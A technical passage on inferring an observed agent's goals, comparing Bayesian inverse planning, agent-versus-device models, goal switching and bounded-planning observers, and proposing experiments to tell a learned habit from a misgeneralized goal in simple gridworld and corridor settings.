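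Another possibility is that the agent planned a stop along the way. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, people inferred a subgoal when routes from several starting places all detoured through the same square, and more readily when the detour was long. The corridor agent turned at $+3$, well short of the old goal, so a planned visit to $+6$ wouldn't explain its path. To test for a planned stop at $+3$, one could start the agent at $-2$ and move the commanded goal to $-7$. An agent with that plan should walk five steps east before turning, while one with a habit of taking three steps east should turn at $+1$.

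### Agents and devices

Inverse planning can't detect a habit of that kind if every candidate explanation includes a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds explanations without one. In the paper's terms, an agent chooses actions that serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes, while a device responds directly to its input. In the paper's gridworlds, a device's only input is its last move and what is in the square ahead. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 situations, and so $4^{24}$, or about $10^{14}$, possible rules.

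The observer averages the probability of a path $\tau$ over all the goals, and separately over all the devices, then compares the two averages:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

The averaging lowers the score of a device explanation if its rule could have produced almost any path. The method classified running in circles as the behavior of a device. It still classified a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away as the behavior of an agent, because no simple reaction explained the path better.

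Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on this calculation. A policy meets it if the policy earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. Some paths went straight to where the goal used to be. Others imitated a policy that had memorized one route, so they wandered at random from an unfamiliar start unless they came across that route. The scores are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a more probable path.

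| Scripted path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the old goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The method distinguished an agent pursuing the wrong goal from a failed repetition of fixed movements, but these were easy cases in which no path turned around. Langosco and colleagues also didn't allow the goal to switch, which Orseau and colleagues had found matters a great deal. One of Orseau and colleagues' paths headed for one balloon and then changed to another. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that could switch goals, where lower scores indicate a better fit. Without switching, the observer would have concluded that the path had no goal.

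The same thing happens in the corridor. Take devices whose next move depends only on their last one, and let the first move be a coin toss. Averaged over all such devices, the path has a probability of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{12}\times\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{192}.$$

The $\tfrac{1}{12}$ covers the moves made after a step east (two east, one west), and the $\tfrac{1}{8}$ covers the seven made after a step west. For an agent with either goal fixed and an unknown error rate, the path has probability $1/1{,}980$, so it is ten times likelier under the device. For an agent that can switch goals, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the probability is about $1/185$. The path is therefore almost exactly as likely under a change of goal as under a rule of "keep going, and occasionally turn around".

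More paths would break the tie, since nothing makes the device stop or slow down at either goal. In larger settings, though, the calculation soon becomes impractical, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. The list of devices matters just as much. A robot policy that replays demonstrated paths is far more complicated than any rule about the last move, and if the list omits such policies, a replay may be mistaken for the pursuit of a goal.

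### Observers who allow for poor planning

An agent with only one goal can also take a detour because it didn't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches a limited number of states, follows the most promising partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The observer infers the goal and the partial plans together.

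In the test mazes, colored gems lay behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. One agent set off with a single key and had to go back for another. The action-noise model, which allowed only for noisy actions, still favored the wrong gem after the agent turned around, because it treated undoing earlier moves as a fairly ordinary mistake. The limited-planning model switched to the right gem, as people did. In a pilot with eight people and ten paths, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for the action-noise model.

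*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mistaken actions, plans and goals. Someone who takes one step out of the house before going back for the keys may have made a slip, but someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first probably had a bad plan. The corridor calculation also treats one stray step differently from three, but it attributes the longer detour to another goal rather than a bad plan. An observer who considers only noise and switching will therefore mistake some bad plans for learned defaults.

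Their model of mistaken goals resembles a default more closely than ordinary switching does. The agent keeps its original goal but may temporarily replace it with a similar one, as when it stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer" and then corrects the word to "pear". To adapt the model to learned defaults, one could make the temporary goal the habitual one instead of a random misspelling. Nobody in that study had a trained habit, so it offers no evidence on how well this adaptation would work.

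In the gem mazes, the model that allows for both bad plans and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people. For paths with only a few false steps, however, simpler models of action noise fitted slightly better.

The amount of planning is usually unknown too. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers both it and the reward from the agent's paths, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines limited search with noisy choice. This extra flexibility can make it harder to tell which goal produced a path, since a small planning budget and an old training goal may explain the same wrong turn equally well.

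The direction of the turn helps distinguish poor planning from pursuit of a habitual goal. A shortsighted planner tends to go where the commanded goal looks close, such as up to a wall with the goal just behind it, and has no special reason to visit the habitual location. In a straight corridor, an agent needs only one step of planning to choose west, so poor planning is a weak explanation for starting east.

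### Changing the conditions

Observers who can only watch may never learn which explanation of the detour is correct, but experimenters can vary the conditions and see how the detour changes. The table gives the simplest form of each explanation, assuming that a visible object marks the old goal and attracts the agent more strongly when the agent is near it.

| Change | Both goals pull throughout | Wrong choice, then a switch | Fixed opening movement | Poor planning |
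|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old goal | detour shrinks or disappears | disappears if the object prompted the choice | stays | stays |
| Start closer to the old goal | agent goes farther toward it | agent reaches it more often before turning | same number of steps | depends on the walls |
| Allow more time before moving | little change | fewer wrong starts if the command takes effect slowly | stays | shrinks |
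| Give the command earlier | little change | turn comes earlier or the detour disappears | stays | shrinks if planning can start sooner |

**Removing the old goal** tests whether the object matters, but it can't show whether the object pulls on the agent constantly or the agent switches between goals. A comparison should remove some other object, as in the robot scenes. If the default goal is only a location, like the maze mouse's corner, there is no object to remove. An experimenter could block the route to it instead, although that also changes the planning problem.

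**Varying the distance** is more informative about how the turn happens. The experimenter can shift the start and the commanded goal together, which keeps the commanded route the same length. If an agent makes no stray moves and has a 5% chance of switching after each step, it will reach a goal six steps away before switching 77% of the time. Frequent turns at the third step would be hard to explain by a constant chance of switching, and would suggest a fixed movement or a switch triggered by something the agent sees there.

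Extra time can help an agent whether or not it has a habit, so the experimenter also needs to record where the agent goes when time is short. An agent that falls back on a habit should go to the habitual location more often than to a control location, whereas one that plans poorly should favor whichever route looks short.

**Giving the command earlier** works best as a test if the experimenter keeps viewing time the same. One group could see the scene for two seconds and receive the command only at the end, while another has both throughout. If the second group makes fewer wrong starts, the agents needed time to process the command. The experimenter can run the same comparison on agents that never trained on the old goal to see whether the command was overcoming a habit or only guiding a plan.
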